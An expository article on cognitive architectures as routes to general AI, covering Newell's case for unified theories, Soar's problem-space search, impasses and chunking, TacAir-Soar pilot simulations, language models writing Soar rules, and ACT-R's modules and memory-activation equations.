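# Cognitive architectures as routes to general artificial intelligence

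## What a cognitive architecture is and what it is meant to achieve

A cognitive architecture is a proposal for the fixed parts of a mind: its memories, the form in which they hold information, the processes that work on them and the mechanisms for learning. Its builders, mostly psychologists and computer scientists, usually present it both as a written theory and as a working computer program. Two of the best known, Soar and ACT-R, date from around 1980; a third, LIDA, came later. Researchers on the most ambitious of these projects hope that one well-chosen set of mechanisms, given enough knowledge, would produce the full range of human abilities.

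### Architecture, content and system

A cognitive architecture consists of the parts of a mind that stay the same while the mind learns and moves from task to task. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare it to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are permanent while the occupants can move or replace the furniture. The furniture corresponds to content, which includes what an agent knows and believes, its skills, and the numerical settings that a neural network acquires in training.

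Suppose a programmer gives one copy of an architecture a few hundred pieces of chess knowledge, such as "if an undefended piece is under attack, consider moving it", and gives another copy cooking knowledge, such as "if the onions have browned, add the stock". The first copy chooses chess moves and the second works through a recipe, but both store their knowledge, match it to the situation and choose a next step in the same way. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, express this as an equation, behaviour = architecture × content. The two terms are multiplied because there is no behaviour if either is missing. An architecture together with its content is a system, a term Rosenbloom (2025) also uses in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*.

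The line between architecture and content depends partly on the level of description. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a word processor, which is content relative to the computer, since it is one of many programs the machine could run, but is the architecture for someone writing a book chapter, since it provides a fixed set of commands that works for any document. Designers also draw the line in different places. One team builds planning into the architecture, while another leaves it to the system's knowledge.

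The distinction between an architecture and the knowledge added to it matters most when assigning credit for a system's success. TacAir-Soar, a program built on Soar, simulated fighter pilots for military training. In one large exercise, it flew about 100 aircraft among 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles. It contained more than 8,000 rules, which its developers derived from expert pilots, standard doctrine and tactics. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, Taatgen and Anderson consider it a great success in functional terms, but ask how much of that success came from Soar and how much from clever modellers and good experts. They have no answer, and it is not clear how anyone could find out without building the same pilots on a rival architecture.

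Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, found that publications often gave too little detail to show whether an ability came from an architecture or from custom work for one application. For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, but Soar itself does not. Kotseruba and Tsotsos stopped trying to separate the two and credited each architecture with everything its agents had demonstrated. A published list of an architecture's abilities may therefore combine those of several systems built on it, and possibly no single system has had them all.

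### Memories, rules and networks

Many architectures divide memory into two parts. Working memory is a small, changing store of what the system is dealing with now, such as its current goal, sensory input and half-finished calculations. Long-term memory holds what the system retains, such as facts, past events and know-how. Know-how is often stored as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. Firing usually changes those contents. Other rules then match, and the cycle repeats.

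Nobody has to write down the order of the steps in advance. In 1962 Newell compared the arrangement to a group of workers looking at one blackboard, each free to add something when he judges it worthwhile. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's career, traces the rules to recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked on puzzles. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which the solver must work out which digit each letter stands for. Many of the subjects' decisions looked to Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon like separate pieces of knowledge, each used when the situation called for it, rather than steps in a fixed routine. If-then rules were a natural notation for such knowledge.

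A program that works on explicit, readable structures of this kind is a symbolic system. Such systems are good at planning and reasoning but weaker at perception and at coping with a changing environment, and supplying their initial knowledge takes a great deal of human work. A learned system is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by numerical weights, and its abilities come mainly from training on data. Kotseruba and Tsotsos call architectures of this type "emergent". They note that these architectures are easier to design but useless until trained, that their knowledge is hard to read because it is spread across the network, and that new learning can damage old.

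The most prominent learned systems today are large language models, which acquire their abilities by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They have far more content than architecture. According to Rosenbloom, a small number of general equations can express the architecture, while the content consists of learned parameters that may number in the trillions.

Hybrids combine the two approaches. A robot may have a symbolic planner and a neural network that processes what its camera sees, or a program may attach numbers to its symbols to mark how easily each can be retrieved from memory. Hybrids were the largest group in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey, though the labels are uncertain, since only 34 of the 84 architectures reviewed came with a label from their own developers. Soar and ACT-R both mix rules with numerical elements, but only ACT-R's developers call it a hybrid.

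### Newell's case for a theory of the whole mind

The classic argument for modelling a whole mind, even though memory or vision alone is hard enough, comes from Allen Newell (1927–1992), who worked in both psychology and artificial intelligence at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The organisers of a psychology symposium had asked him to comment on its papers, and their excellence worried him. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) listed 59 phenomena that experimenters were studying, among them the way people search a memorised list and the illusion that the moon is larger near the horizon. It also listed 24 either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature versus nurture and serial versus parallel processing. Newell doubted that psychologists would have a science of the mind if they carried on for thirty years and added another hundred phenomena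 and another forty oppositions, because the old questions never seemed to be settled. For example, hundreds of papers had already tried to explain why people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs, and *Science* had just published a new explanation.

Newell argued that people can do the same task in very different ways, depending on their goals, their background knowledge and small details of the set-up. An experimenter who does not know which method a subject used cannot interpret the result, and one who averages over several methods may find a pattern that fits none of the subjects. For example, if every learner masters a task in a single step, but at different times, the group average will show a smooth, gradual improvement. He argued that psychologists lacked a model of the control structure, the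 part of the mind that determines which operation comes next. Without one, a critic can always prolong a dispute by proposing another way the subject might have done the task.

He offered three remedies. Researchers could build models complete enough to carry out the experimental task themselves, study one complex task, such as chess, in all its aspects, or keep the many small tasks but write a single program that takes in the instructions for each and performs them all. The last remedy is in effect a call for a cognitive architecture. Production systems were the only model of human control he knew of at the time.

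The paper offers little evidence for its argument. Newell drew up his list of phenomena in a few minutes, did not try to measure whether findings were accumulating, and admitted that half of him was delighted with how fast the field was moving. Lehman and colleagues illustrate the stronger part of the argument with a jigsaw puzzle. Each discipline produces what Newell called microtheories, small accounts of single regularities, and cuts its own corner of the picture into pieces without checking whether they fit anyone else's. But one mind produces all the regularities, so the mechanisms behind them must be compatible, though they need not be the same. The only way to find out whether the proposed mechanisms are compatible is to try to fit them together.

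Newell made that attempt in the William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987 and in the book that followed, *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). He used "unified theory" to mean one set of mechanisms that accounts for the full range of human perception, thought and action. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992) summarizes the book's examples, which apply Soar to quick responses to signals, typing, memory, the learning of skills, logic puzzles, language and children's development on a balance-beam task. Newell granted that the treatments "vary in depth and adequacy". He presented Soar as one example of a unified theory because he thought the field needed several rival attempts before it could settle on one. He compared the process to the high jump, where each new entrant has to clear a rising bar to qualify.

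Simon preferred programs that covered a good range of tasks without claiming to model the whole mind. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition*, a critical study of Newell's book, argues that Newell had not adequately answered the difficulties that faced the grand psychological theories of the 1930s.

### Two aims

Researchers build cognitive architectures to explain human minds, to create generally capable machines, or both. Langley and colleagues insist that these aims are compatible, and researchers pursuing each aim have borrowed from the other group. The aims differ over human failings, since a psychologist wants the program to make the same mistakes as people, at the same speed, while an engineer would prefer it to make none.

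One example is the goal stack, a device from ordinary programming that keeps track of unfinished goals and returns to them in order, without error or effort. Early production-system architectures relied on it. Psychologists then studied people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs while keeping them in order of size. Errors depended on how long ago a person had last attended to a goal, and eye-tracking suggested that people often forgot goals and worked them out again by looking back at the puzzle. Although the goal stack worked well as engineering, ACT-R's developers responded by removing it, as Taatgen and Anderson recount, so that modellers had to store goals in a memory that can fail.

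ACT-R is closest to the psychological aim. Most publications on it report how accurately its models fit human reaction times and error rates, and more recent work compares its activity with brain scans. Work on Soar has put more emphasis on what the system can do. Rosenbloom, one of Soar's original developers, says that it gave up some accuracy for breadth. He defends this choice by analogy with abstraction planning, in which a program first solves a problem in outline and then fills in the details. He suggests that starting from an approximate model of the whole may work better than perfecting one part and trying to extend it. LIDA falls somewhere between ACT-R and Soar. Its design draws on global workspace theory, a psychological account of consciousness in which many processes compete for a limited store and the winner's content goes out to all the others, but its developers also want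 a generally intelligent machine. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list all three among the few architectures that explicitly pursue artificial general intelligence, although ACT-R's inclusion does not fit well with Rosenbloom's description of it as strongly putting cognitive science first.

General intelligence can be defined, without favouring any of these aims from the start, as the ability to perform a broad range of tasks and learn new ones. This is much narrower than what a human cognitive architecture has to support according to Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989). *Symbolic architectures for cognition* lists flexible behaviour first, then requirements such as acting in real time, using language, learning continuously from experience, living in a community and having a sense of self. Any programmable architecture provides flexibility, the paper notes, so the choice between designs has to depend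 on the other requirements. The definition used here keeps only learning from among those. It does not require consciousness or resemblance to people, and it can be applied to a machine of any construction.

A system can meet the competence half of the definition without meeting the learning half. TacAir-Soar's developers switched off Soar's learning mechanism because a simulated pilot that learned would not have served the project's goals, so all of its competence came from what they had built in. A language model covers a very wide range of subjects, but Rosenbloom counts the lack of learning during use among the gaps in purely generative architectures.

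### A small field beside a large one

Cognitive architectures and mainstream artificial intelligence grew out of the same early programs. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw, produced the first mechanical proof of a theorem, but it could only do logic. The following year the three began work on the General Problem Solver, which separated the method for solving problems from the description of any particular problem. Given a goal, it looked for the most important difference between the present situation and the goal, then picked an action that would reduce it. Taatgen and Anderson call it a "proto-architecture" because a modeller only had to describe a new problem in the program's terms and run it. A person still had to write that description, however, and deciding what matters in a problem is often the hard part.

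The word "architecture" came from computer science, which had taken it from building. Cognitive architectures and expert systems, which are programs with specialist skill in one narrow domain, both grew from production rules. Newell lectured on these rules at Stanford in 1967, and two members of his audience, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, went on to use them in DENDRAL, the forerunner of expert systems. Newell and his students meanwhile tried to build large, general production systems. One such effort, which Newell described as "a first-class failure", led to Soar in 1982. Despite this shared origin, Langley and colleagues call architectures in some ways the antithesis of expert systems.

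As artificial intelligence matured, it split into specialities with their own goals and tests, and research on complete minds became one of them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's timeline shows a burst of symbolic architectures from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, while most of those begun after 2000 are hybrids. They estimate that there are around 300 architectures in total, at least a third of them active, but no exhaustive list exists. The timeline includes 195, gathered from 17 surveys, online catalogues and search results. A handful, including Soar, ACT-R and LIDA, appear in most of those sources, while many others are only briefly mentioned in a catalogue. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed 84 in detail, selecting only working programs with at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of these, 49 were still active in 2016.

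These numbers suggest that researchers more often built new architectures than adopted existing ones. Each project started from its own assumptions about cognition, which made comparison difficult, and learning one architecture well takes considerable effort. Simon complained in a 1998 talk that cognitive modelling had too many brand names, which drew attention to whole systems and away from the mechanisms that worked. Soar's developers later adopted a form of declarative memory, the memory for facts, from ACT-R, and both projects took modules for perception and movement from a third architecture, EPIC. The survey's size also overstates the amount of work on general intelligence, since most of the architectures in it aim at something narrower, such as attention, emotion or the inspection of surfaces.

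Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, developed almost entirely outside this community. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left it out of their review because they judged that its techniques mainly served practical problems and did not amount to a unified framework. They still expected it to play some part in future architectures. Nine years later, Rosenbloom compared language models directly with cognitive architectures as rival theories of the whole mind.

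## Soar: solving problems with rules and learning from deadlocks

Soar treats every task as a search. The agent starts in one state, has to reach another, and at each step chooses an operator, which is an action or a mental step that changes the state. The possible states and the operators that lead between them form a problem space. Soar is based on the hypothesis that all goal-directed behaviour, including planning, comes down to selecting and applying one operator after another in such a space. The name once stood for "state, operator and result". John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the architecture at Carnegie Mellon, where it grew out of Laird's doctoral thesis, and a group led by Laird and Robert Wray still maintains it.

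For example, an agent might have to measure out exactly 1 litre of water from a river using two unmarked jugs, which hold 5 litres and 3 litres. A state is the amount of water in each jug. The operators are filling a jug, emptying it, and pouring one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full.

### The decision cycle

Soar repeats one cycle for as long as it runs. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides this cycle into five phases and follows the jug puzzle through them. In the input phase, information from outside enters working memory, in this case that both jugs are empty and the target is 1 litre. In the elaboration phase, all rules whose conditions match fire in parallel. Some add simple inferences, such as how much room a jug has left. Others propose operators ("if a jug is not full, consider filling it") or state preferences among the proposed operators.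 In the third phase, Soar selects one operator, and in the fourth, rules specific to that operator apply it by changing working memory. Finally, the output phase passes any commands to the agent's motors or to a simulated world.

A preference can mark an operator as acceptable, as better or worse than another, as the best or worst of all, or as one to reject. It can also mark operators as indifferent, in which case Soar picks among them at random. Soar uses the same decision procedure for every task to choose an operator based on these preferences. Most production systems have to choose which matching rule to fire, but Soar fires all of them, and each adds knowledge about what to do next. A programmer can therefore add one rule that advises against emptying a jug the agent has just filled, without changing the other rules. But Soar can select only one operator at a time, which creates a bottleneck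 at the end of each cycle. In Soar's account of human thought, each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.

### Impasses and substates

Often the preferences do not determine a choice, and Soar reaches an impasse. The Soar manual lists three kinds of impasse: no rule proposes a new operator, rules propose several operators that the preferences fail to separate, or Soar has selected an operator but lacks the knowledge to apply it. Finer classifications split the second kind into ties, where no preference ranks the candidates, and conflicts, where one preference ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. They also include constraint failures, for example when preferences require two different operators at once.

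Soar responds to each of these impasses by creating a substate, a temporary workspace for finding whatever was missing. It runs the ordinary decision cycle inside the substate. The Soar tutorial explains that after a tie, the goal is to find out which candidate is best. Rules in the substate propose one evaluation operator for each candidate, and each evaluation ends in success, failure or a number. When Soar has an operator that it cannot apply directly, such as intercepting an enemy aircraft, the goal is to carry it out through smaller operators. A substate can reach an impasse of its own, and Soar then creates another substate beneath it. Once a result reaches the state above and resolves the impasse, Soar deletes the substate and keeps only the result.

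Soar therefore needs no separate modules for planning or for breaking a task into parts. One of the project's first findings was that many general search methods emerge from this arrangement without being explicitly programmed. An agent that can score each candidate and always takes the highest is hill climbing. An agent that can only recognise the goal on reaching it will simulate sequences of moves until one gets there.

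An impasse gives the agent a goal but not a way to reach it. If the agent has no rules for evaluating the candidate operators, the substate also reaches an impasse, and the stack of substates can in theory grow forever. Yuan and colleagues describe a jug-puzzle agent that looped endlessly because it ran out of operators to propose and had no adequate way to handle the impasse.

### Solving the jug puzzle twice

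The shortest solution takes four moves. The agent fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, fills the small jug again and pours until the large one is full, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug. Suppose the agent's rules propose every legal move but don't rank them.

One move before the end, each jug contains 3 litres. The agent can fill the large jug, empty the large jug, empty the small jug, or pour the small jug into the large one. It has no preferences that rank these moves, so they tie. Soar opens a substate that lists all four, and the agent tries each on an imaginary copy of the jugs. Filling the large jug gives 5 and 3 litres, and emptying either jug leaves 3 litres in the other. Pouring moves 2 litres into the large jug and leaves the 1 litre required in the small one, so the substate returns a preference marking the pour as best. This resolves the tie, Soar deletes the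 substate, and the agent pours.

Chunking now turns this episode into a rule. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the manual, Soar records every rule that fires, including which items in working memory matched and which tests they passed. When a substate produces a result, chunking follows the record backwards from the result to the facts in the original state on which it depended. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In English, the new rule would read roughly as follows:

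*If the target is 1 litre, the 5-litre jug holds 3 litres, the 3-litre jug is full, and pouring the small jug into the large one is among the proposed moves, then mark that move as best.*

The rule leaves out the three failed trials, the colour of the jugs and how the agent got there, because the successful result did not depend on them. It therefore applies whenever the same situation comes up again, but it would not help with jugs of 7 and 9 litres. How far a learned rule generalises depends on how a programmer described the problem in the original rules.

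At the start, both jugs are empty and no single move reaches the goal, so the agent has to look further ahead. It imagines filling the small jug, reaches another tie in the imagined state, opens a substate inside the first, and continues until it finds the 1 litre four moves deep. It also needs a rule against revisiting earlier states, or it could fill and empty the same jug indefinitely. As each level returns a success to the one above, chunking adds a rule for that level. On the second attempt, the learned rules supply a preference at every step, so the agent makes all four moves without a tie or a substate. Yuan and colleagues count the starting state as a cycle, which makes five cycles in all. By comparison, the basic hand-written rules in their experiments averaged 86 cycles on puzzles that could be solved in five.

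*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which relates Soar to programs built around language models, calls this ability the most remarkable of Soar's ways of learning, because an agent that writes its own rules is "effectively updating its source code". However, chunking stores conclusions that the agent could already reach by thinking, so it makes the agent faster without teaching it anything new about the world. If the evaluation in the substate was mistaken, the new rule preserves the mistake.

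### Later memories and other ways to learn

Early Soar was a strict test of how much one mechanism could do. It stored all long-term knowledge as rules and learned only by chunking. In *Introduction to Soar*, Laird (2022) describes an architecture with several more parts.

Reinforcement learning lets an agent learn from reward when it has no way of working out the answer in advance. Some rules attach a number to an operator as an estimate of the reward to expect from choosing it. After each choice, Soar adjusts the number in proportion to the error in the estimate:

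new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next operator − old value)

Here α sets the size of the correction and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose an agent in the jug puzzle receives a reward only when it reaches 1 litre. Over many attempts, it would first raise the value of the last pour, then of the move before it, and so on back to the start. Chunking can produce a usable rule from a single success, but only if the agent can simulate the moves correctly.

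Semantic memory stores facts, such as the capacity of a particular jug. A rule places a query in a reserved part of working memory, and Soar returns the matching fact with the highest activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the agent has used that fact. Episodic memory automatically saves snapshots of working memory in the order they occur. An agent can retrieve a past episode that resembles the present, then step through the later snapshots to see what happened next. It can use this to predict the effects of an action it has no rules for.

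The last major addition to Soar is a spatial system, which represents a scene as objects with shapes, positions and sizes. Rules can query it for relations such as whether two objects touch. An agent can also place an imaginary object in the scene and check whether it would collide with a real one. Programmers used this kind of imagery, together with reinforcement learning, in agents for arcade games such as *Frogger II* and *Space Invaders*.

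These parts made Soar more capable but less uniform than it originally was. They also made it more like its main rival, ACT-R. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, finds the two similar in structure and attributes their remaining differences to their builders' different aims.

### Simulated pilots

TacAir-Soar, the fighter-pilot program, is the best test of whether Soar works outside puzzles. It could fly most of the United States military's fixed-wing missions, including strikes, air patrols, refuelling and attacks on air defences. In the Synthetic Theater of War exercise of 1997, it flew about 700 flights in 48 continuous hours. The simulated pilots chose their own actions once they had their orders, and accepted new orders in flight. The exercise showed that the rules could run in real time on a large scale, but it did not compare the program with human pilots.

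A smaller exercise the following year came closer to doing so. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison's *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* describes five days of training in July 1998, in which TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties in the same formations as people in flight simulators. For the first two days it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainee pilots did. Its aircraft were supposed to be bombing airfields and suppressing air defences, but they were too busy fighting off attackers that the human escorts had let through. By the third day the trainees were shooting down as many aircraft as TacAir-Soar. By the end of the week they were protecting the formation well enough for the simulated aircraft to reach their targets almost every time.

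The trainees improved during the week, while TacAir-Soar, with its learning mechanism switched off, did not. The comparison is also informal, because the exercise was meant to train people. Nielsen also worked for the company bringing the program into military use. As evidence that its flying looked human, Nielsen and colleagues describe a pilot who lost his flight leader, mistakenly joined a TacAir-Soar aircraft and followed it for some distance. At close range, though, observers could see that its flight corrections were jerky.

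In a demonstration later in 1998, TacAir-Soar served as wingman to a human pilot, taking spoken orders through speech-recognition software. New pilots needed about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. One pilot used it loosely, and the simulated wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot then ordered it to turn, it held its course and asked for an authentication code, because its developers had written the official procedure for unknown orders into its rules. It could not interpret orders outside the fixed vocabulary, but this mattered less in military flying than elsewhere because pilots already speak in standard phrases.

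### When learning makes an agent slower

A learned rule saves deliberation, but Soar has to check the rule's conditions against working memory on every cycle, whether or not the rule is useful. This checking can take more time than the rule saves. If a rule has six conditions and ten items in working memory could satisfy each of them, Soar has to consider a million combinations in the worst case to find those that fit together. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom showed in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and Its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990) that such rules do arise. An agent could need fewer steps after learning and still take longer to finish.

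Their remedy was to limit what a rule can express. If each attribute of an object may have only one value, a condition has at most one item to match once Soar has identified the object, so the combinations never multiply. This restriction makes descriptions of the world clumsier. A square on a board, for example, needs a separate attribute for its neighbour in each direction, instead of one attribute that holds all four. A rule learned about the neighbour to the north then does not carry over to the one to the south, so the agent may have to learn several rules where one would have been enough.

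*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces the problem to the learning process. It analyzes the stages by which Soar converts an episode of problem solving into a rule, and finds that the conversion adds unnecessary computation. For example, if other rules steered the original search past most of the candidates and the new rule omits that guidance, matching the new rule means considering all of them. With the conversion repaired, using a learned rule cannot take more computation than the problem solving it replaces. This is a better solution than restricting the language, because programmers can still describe the world as they like. It does not guarantee a faster agent, since a rule that seldom applies adds work to every cycle but saves work only occasionally.

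A large number of rules can slow an agent even if each rule takes little time to match. Robert Doorenbos tested this in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (1993), using Soar systems that kept learning far longer than earlier ones. The standard matching method slowed down as rules accumulated, partly because each change in working memory affected more of them. Doorenbos modified the method to skip rules that could not match at that moment, and two of the systems then learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. This largely resolves the worry about the number of rules, at least for systems like these. Together, the three results suggest that slow matching is an engineering problem with workable solutions rather than a flaw in the idea of learning from impasses.

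### Who writes the rules?

Getting an agent's first rules is a harder problem. Chunking needs existing knowledge to work on, and the standard way to build a Soar agent is still to write its rules by hand. TacAir-Soar needed thousands of them for one profession. Unless the knowledge can come from somewhere else, an architecture meant for any task will in practice perform only the tasks that programmers have written rules for.

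Rosie, an agent from Laird's group, learns games and puzzles partly from a teacher, who explains the legal moves, the goal and any losing conditions in simple English. When Rosie meets a word it does not know, it asks for a definition or an example. It then plays the game, or solves the puzzle by searching ahead. Because it stores concepts separately from the game in which it learned them, it can reuse them in the next one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* cites this work as a case of interactive learning through language. Instruction reduces the programming for each new task, but programmers still had to supply the rules Rosie uses to interpret sentences, relate words to what it sees and ask questions. Rosie's games are also simple enough for a teacher to define completely in a few sentences, whereas flying a fighter is not.

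Large language models are another source of knowledge for Soar. Laird's group has mostly used them to supply information. In the group's STARS method, the Soar agent analyses, repairs and selects from a language model's answers so that it accepts only what fits its situation. Yuan and colleagues went further with NL2GenSym, which has language models write Soar's rules.

Their program consists of two language models, a generator and a critic. The generator receives a jug puzzle in ordinary English, relevant passages from Soar's documentation and tutorials, and a complete set of working rules as an example. It writes a new set of rules, which Soar immediately runs. The critic then reads the error messages, the record of the run and the number of cycles, and suggests changes for the next draft. The best rule sets so far become examples for later rounds.

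Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 puzzles, counting a run as a failure if it passed 500,000 cycles without reaching the target. Language models given only the puzzle and no example never produced a working set of rules. The table compares the hand-written rules, a single attempt by a large Gemini model given those rules as an example, and NL2GenSym with two different models.

| Puzzles solved | Hand-written rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | NL2GenSym, Gemini 2.5 Flash | NL2GenSym, Qwen Max |
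|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25) | 25 | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Medium (25) | 25 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Hard (30) | 14 | 6 | 23 | 26 |
| Three jugs (20) | 20 | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| All (100) | 84 | 55 | 86 | 91 |
| Average cycles when solved | 27,019 | 20,344 | 14 | 16 |

The shortest solutions averaged about 8 cycles, so the gain in speed is very large. Without the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and solutions again took thousands of times as many cycles as necessary. In one puzzle, the generator's seventeenth draft predicted the outcome of each move, ruled out moves that led back to an earlier state and prioritized any move that reached the target.

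The gain in reliability is much smaller. Outside the hard group, the hand-written rules solved all 70 puzzles, while the two versions of NL2GenSym solved 63 and 65. The hand-written rules were also deliberately simple, and an experienced Soar programmer would probably have included the standard trick of avoiding earlier states. Yuan and colleagues argue from the smaller Gemini model's success that good design can matter more than model size, but they compared many tested drafts from that model with a single untested attempt by the larger one.

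NL2GenSym was also given a complete set of rules as its first example, and those rules already solved most of the puzzles. The new rules were faster but less general. The original rule for filling a jug works for a jug of any size, whereas the published examples of generated rules specify jugs of 7 and 9 litres, or 4 and 9, so a different pair of jugs would need a different set. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated drafting is expensive, that later drafts are not always better, and that the jug puzzle is far tidier than most real tasks.

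Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*, gave language models the narrower job of translating a finished program from one architecture to the other. If this worked well, researchers could reuse each other's models and compare the two architectures on the same knowledge. The test program counted up from one number to another. The study used ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4o, both old by the time of publication. ChatGPT made six attempts in each direction, and experts corrected its drafts by pointing out errors in further prompts.

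Even counting was awkward because the two architectures divide the work differently. ACT-R keeps information in several small stores called buffers, and a single rule can test more than one buffer at once. Translating such a rule into Soar required a sequence of operators. Translating from Soar to ACT-R required explicit rules for what Soar does automatically when it ranks operators or resolves an impasse. ChatGPT sometimes used buffers that do not exist.

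Ganeriwala and colleagues report syntax error rates in the first drafts of 67% for translations into Soar and 72% for translations into ACT-R. They do not explain what these are percentages of, and 72% cannot be a share of six attempts. They also report that every translation succeeded after two rounds of correction, but that the average number of rounds was 2.5 in one direction and 2.2 in the other. These claims can both be true only if they count rounds differently. Twelve attempts at one very simple task are enough to show little more than that the method is feasible. Each success also depended on someone who knew both architectures well enough to spot the mistakes, and fewer people can do that than can program in just one of them.

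## ACT-R: predicting human memory, timing and choice

An ACT-R model of the water-measuring puzzle is meant to take about as long as a person would and go wrong in the same places, whereas a Soar agent only has to measure out the litre. ACT-R stands for Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational, and its main developer is John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon. *Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) traces "rational" to a change in Anderson's approach around 1990. He had mainly asked which mechanisms the mind uses, but he began to ask what the best solutions to people's common problems would be, assuming that evolution has brought human memory and decision-making close to them. This assumption narrows the search for mechanisms, because most of those a theorist could invent would perform much worse.

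### Modules, buffers and one rule at a time

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that each handle one kind of information. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules for locating objects, identifying them, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals, along with simpler ones for hearing and speech. Later versions have a separate module for intermediate results, such as 3x = 12 when someone solves 3x − 10 = 2 in their head.

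Each module has a buffer that holds one memory item at a time. ACT-R researchers call these items chunks, which are unrelated to Soar's chunking. Production rules respond only to the contents of the buffers. Anderson and his co-workers compare this to how people are aware of the object they are attending to and not of everything in view.

In each cycle, ACT-R compares its rules with the buffers, selects one rule that matches and fires it. The rule can change a buffer or send a request to a module. A cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, as in Soar, but Soar fires every matching rule before it selects an operator. Suppose someone has to type the answer to 3 + 4. One rule requests the sum from the memory module. When the answer arrives, a second rule makes the hand press the 7 key. The two rules together take about 100 milliseconds, and the rest of the response time comes from reading the problem,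 retrieving the fact and moving the finger.

ACT-R fires only one rule at a time, but its modules work in parallel, so this limit causes a delay only when two tasks need a rule at the same moment. In a 1997 experiment by Schumacher and colleagues, people took 445 milliseconds on average to identify a tone aloud and 279 milliseconds to press a key showing where something had appeared on a screen. When they did both at once, the times were 456 and 283 milliseconds, so there was almost no interference. In ACT-R's model of the experiment, detecting a tone takes longer than detecting a position, so the two tasks rarely need a rule at the same time, and if they did, one would wait up to 50 milliseconds. Other researchers later found some interference even after long practice. They thought the longest delay was probably 20 to 40 milliseconds, though their data also allowed 50.

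Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that ACT-R makes some large simplifications. Its perceptual modules imitate how long it takes to see or hear something, but they do not turn patterns of light into objects, as a robot must. The theory also assigns the selection of rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The researchers call the idea that all neural processing passes through these structures "simply false", because areas of the cortex also connect to each other directly.

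### When a memory comes to mind

ACT-R gives every memory item an activation, a number that determines how likely the item is to come to mind and how quickly. Part of it, the base-level activation, depends on past use:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here B is the base-level activation, n is the number of times the person has used the item, t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each use, d is the rate of decay and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers usually set d to 0.5. *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory* (Brasoveanu, 2015) shows that each use then contributes 1/√t to the sum. The equation comes from the "rational" approach. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler used sources such as newspaper headlines to study how the pattern of an item's past occurrences predicts whether it will occur again. They found that the equation tracks the logarithm of the odds that it will.

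The rest of the activation comes from the current context, plus some random noise. The 2005 ACT-R tutorial, *Activation and Context*, explains that the items in the current goal spread activation to related memories. The total is:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + ε

A is the total activation and ε is the noise. Each W is the attention given to one element of the current goal. Attention is normally split equally, so with three elements each W is 1/3. Each S is the strength of the association between that element and the memory item. Modellers calculate it as M − ln(fan), where M is a constant, often between 1.5 and 2, and the fan is the number of facts linked to the element. As a person learns more facts about an element, S falls and the element becomes less helpful for recalling any one of those facts.

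ACT-R retrieves an item only if its activation is above a threshold. Because of the noise, this is a matter of probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

P is the probability of retrieval, A is now the activation before noise, τ is the threshold and s sets the amount of noise, typically about 0.4. The letter e stands for the constant 2.718. If retrieval succeeds, it takes T seconds:

T = F × e^(−A)

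F, the latency factor, converts activation into seconds.

For example, suppose someone used a door code 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, and nothing in the context helps them remember it. The two uses contribute 0.316 and 0.100, so the activation is ln(0.416), or −0.88. With a latency factor of 0.5, retrieval takes about 1.2 seconds. If they had also used the code 1 second ago, that use would add 1 to the sum. Activation would rise to 0.35, and retrieval would take about 0.35 seconds. With a threshold of −1 and noise of 0.4, the chance of remembering the code would rise from 58% to 97%.

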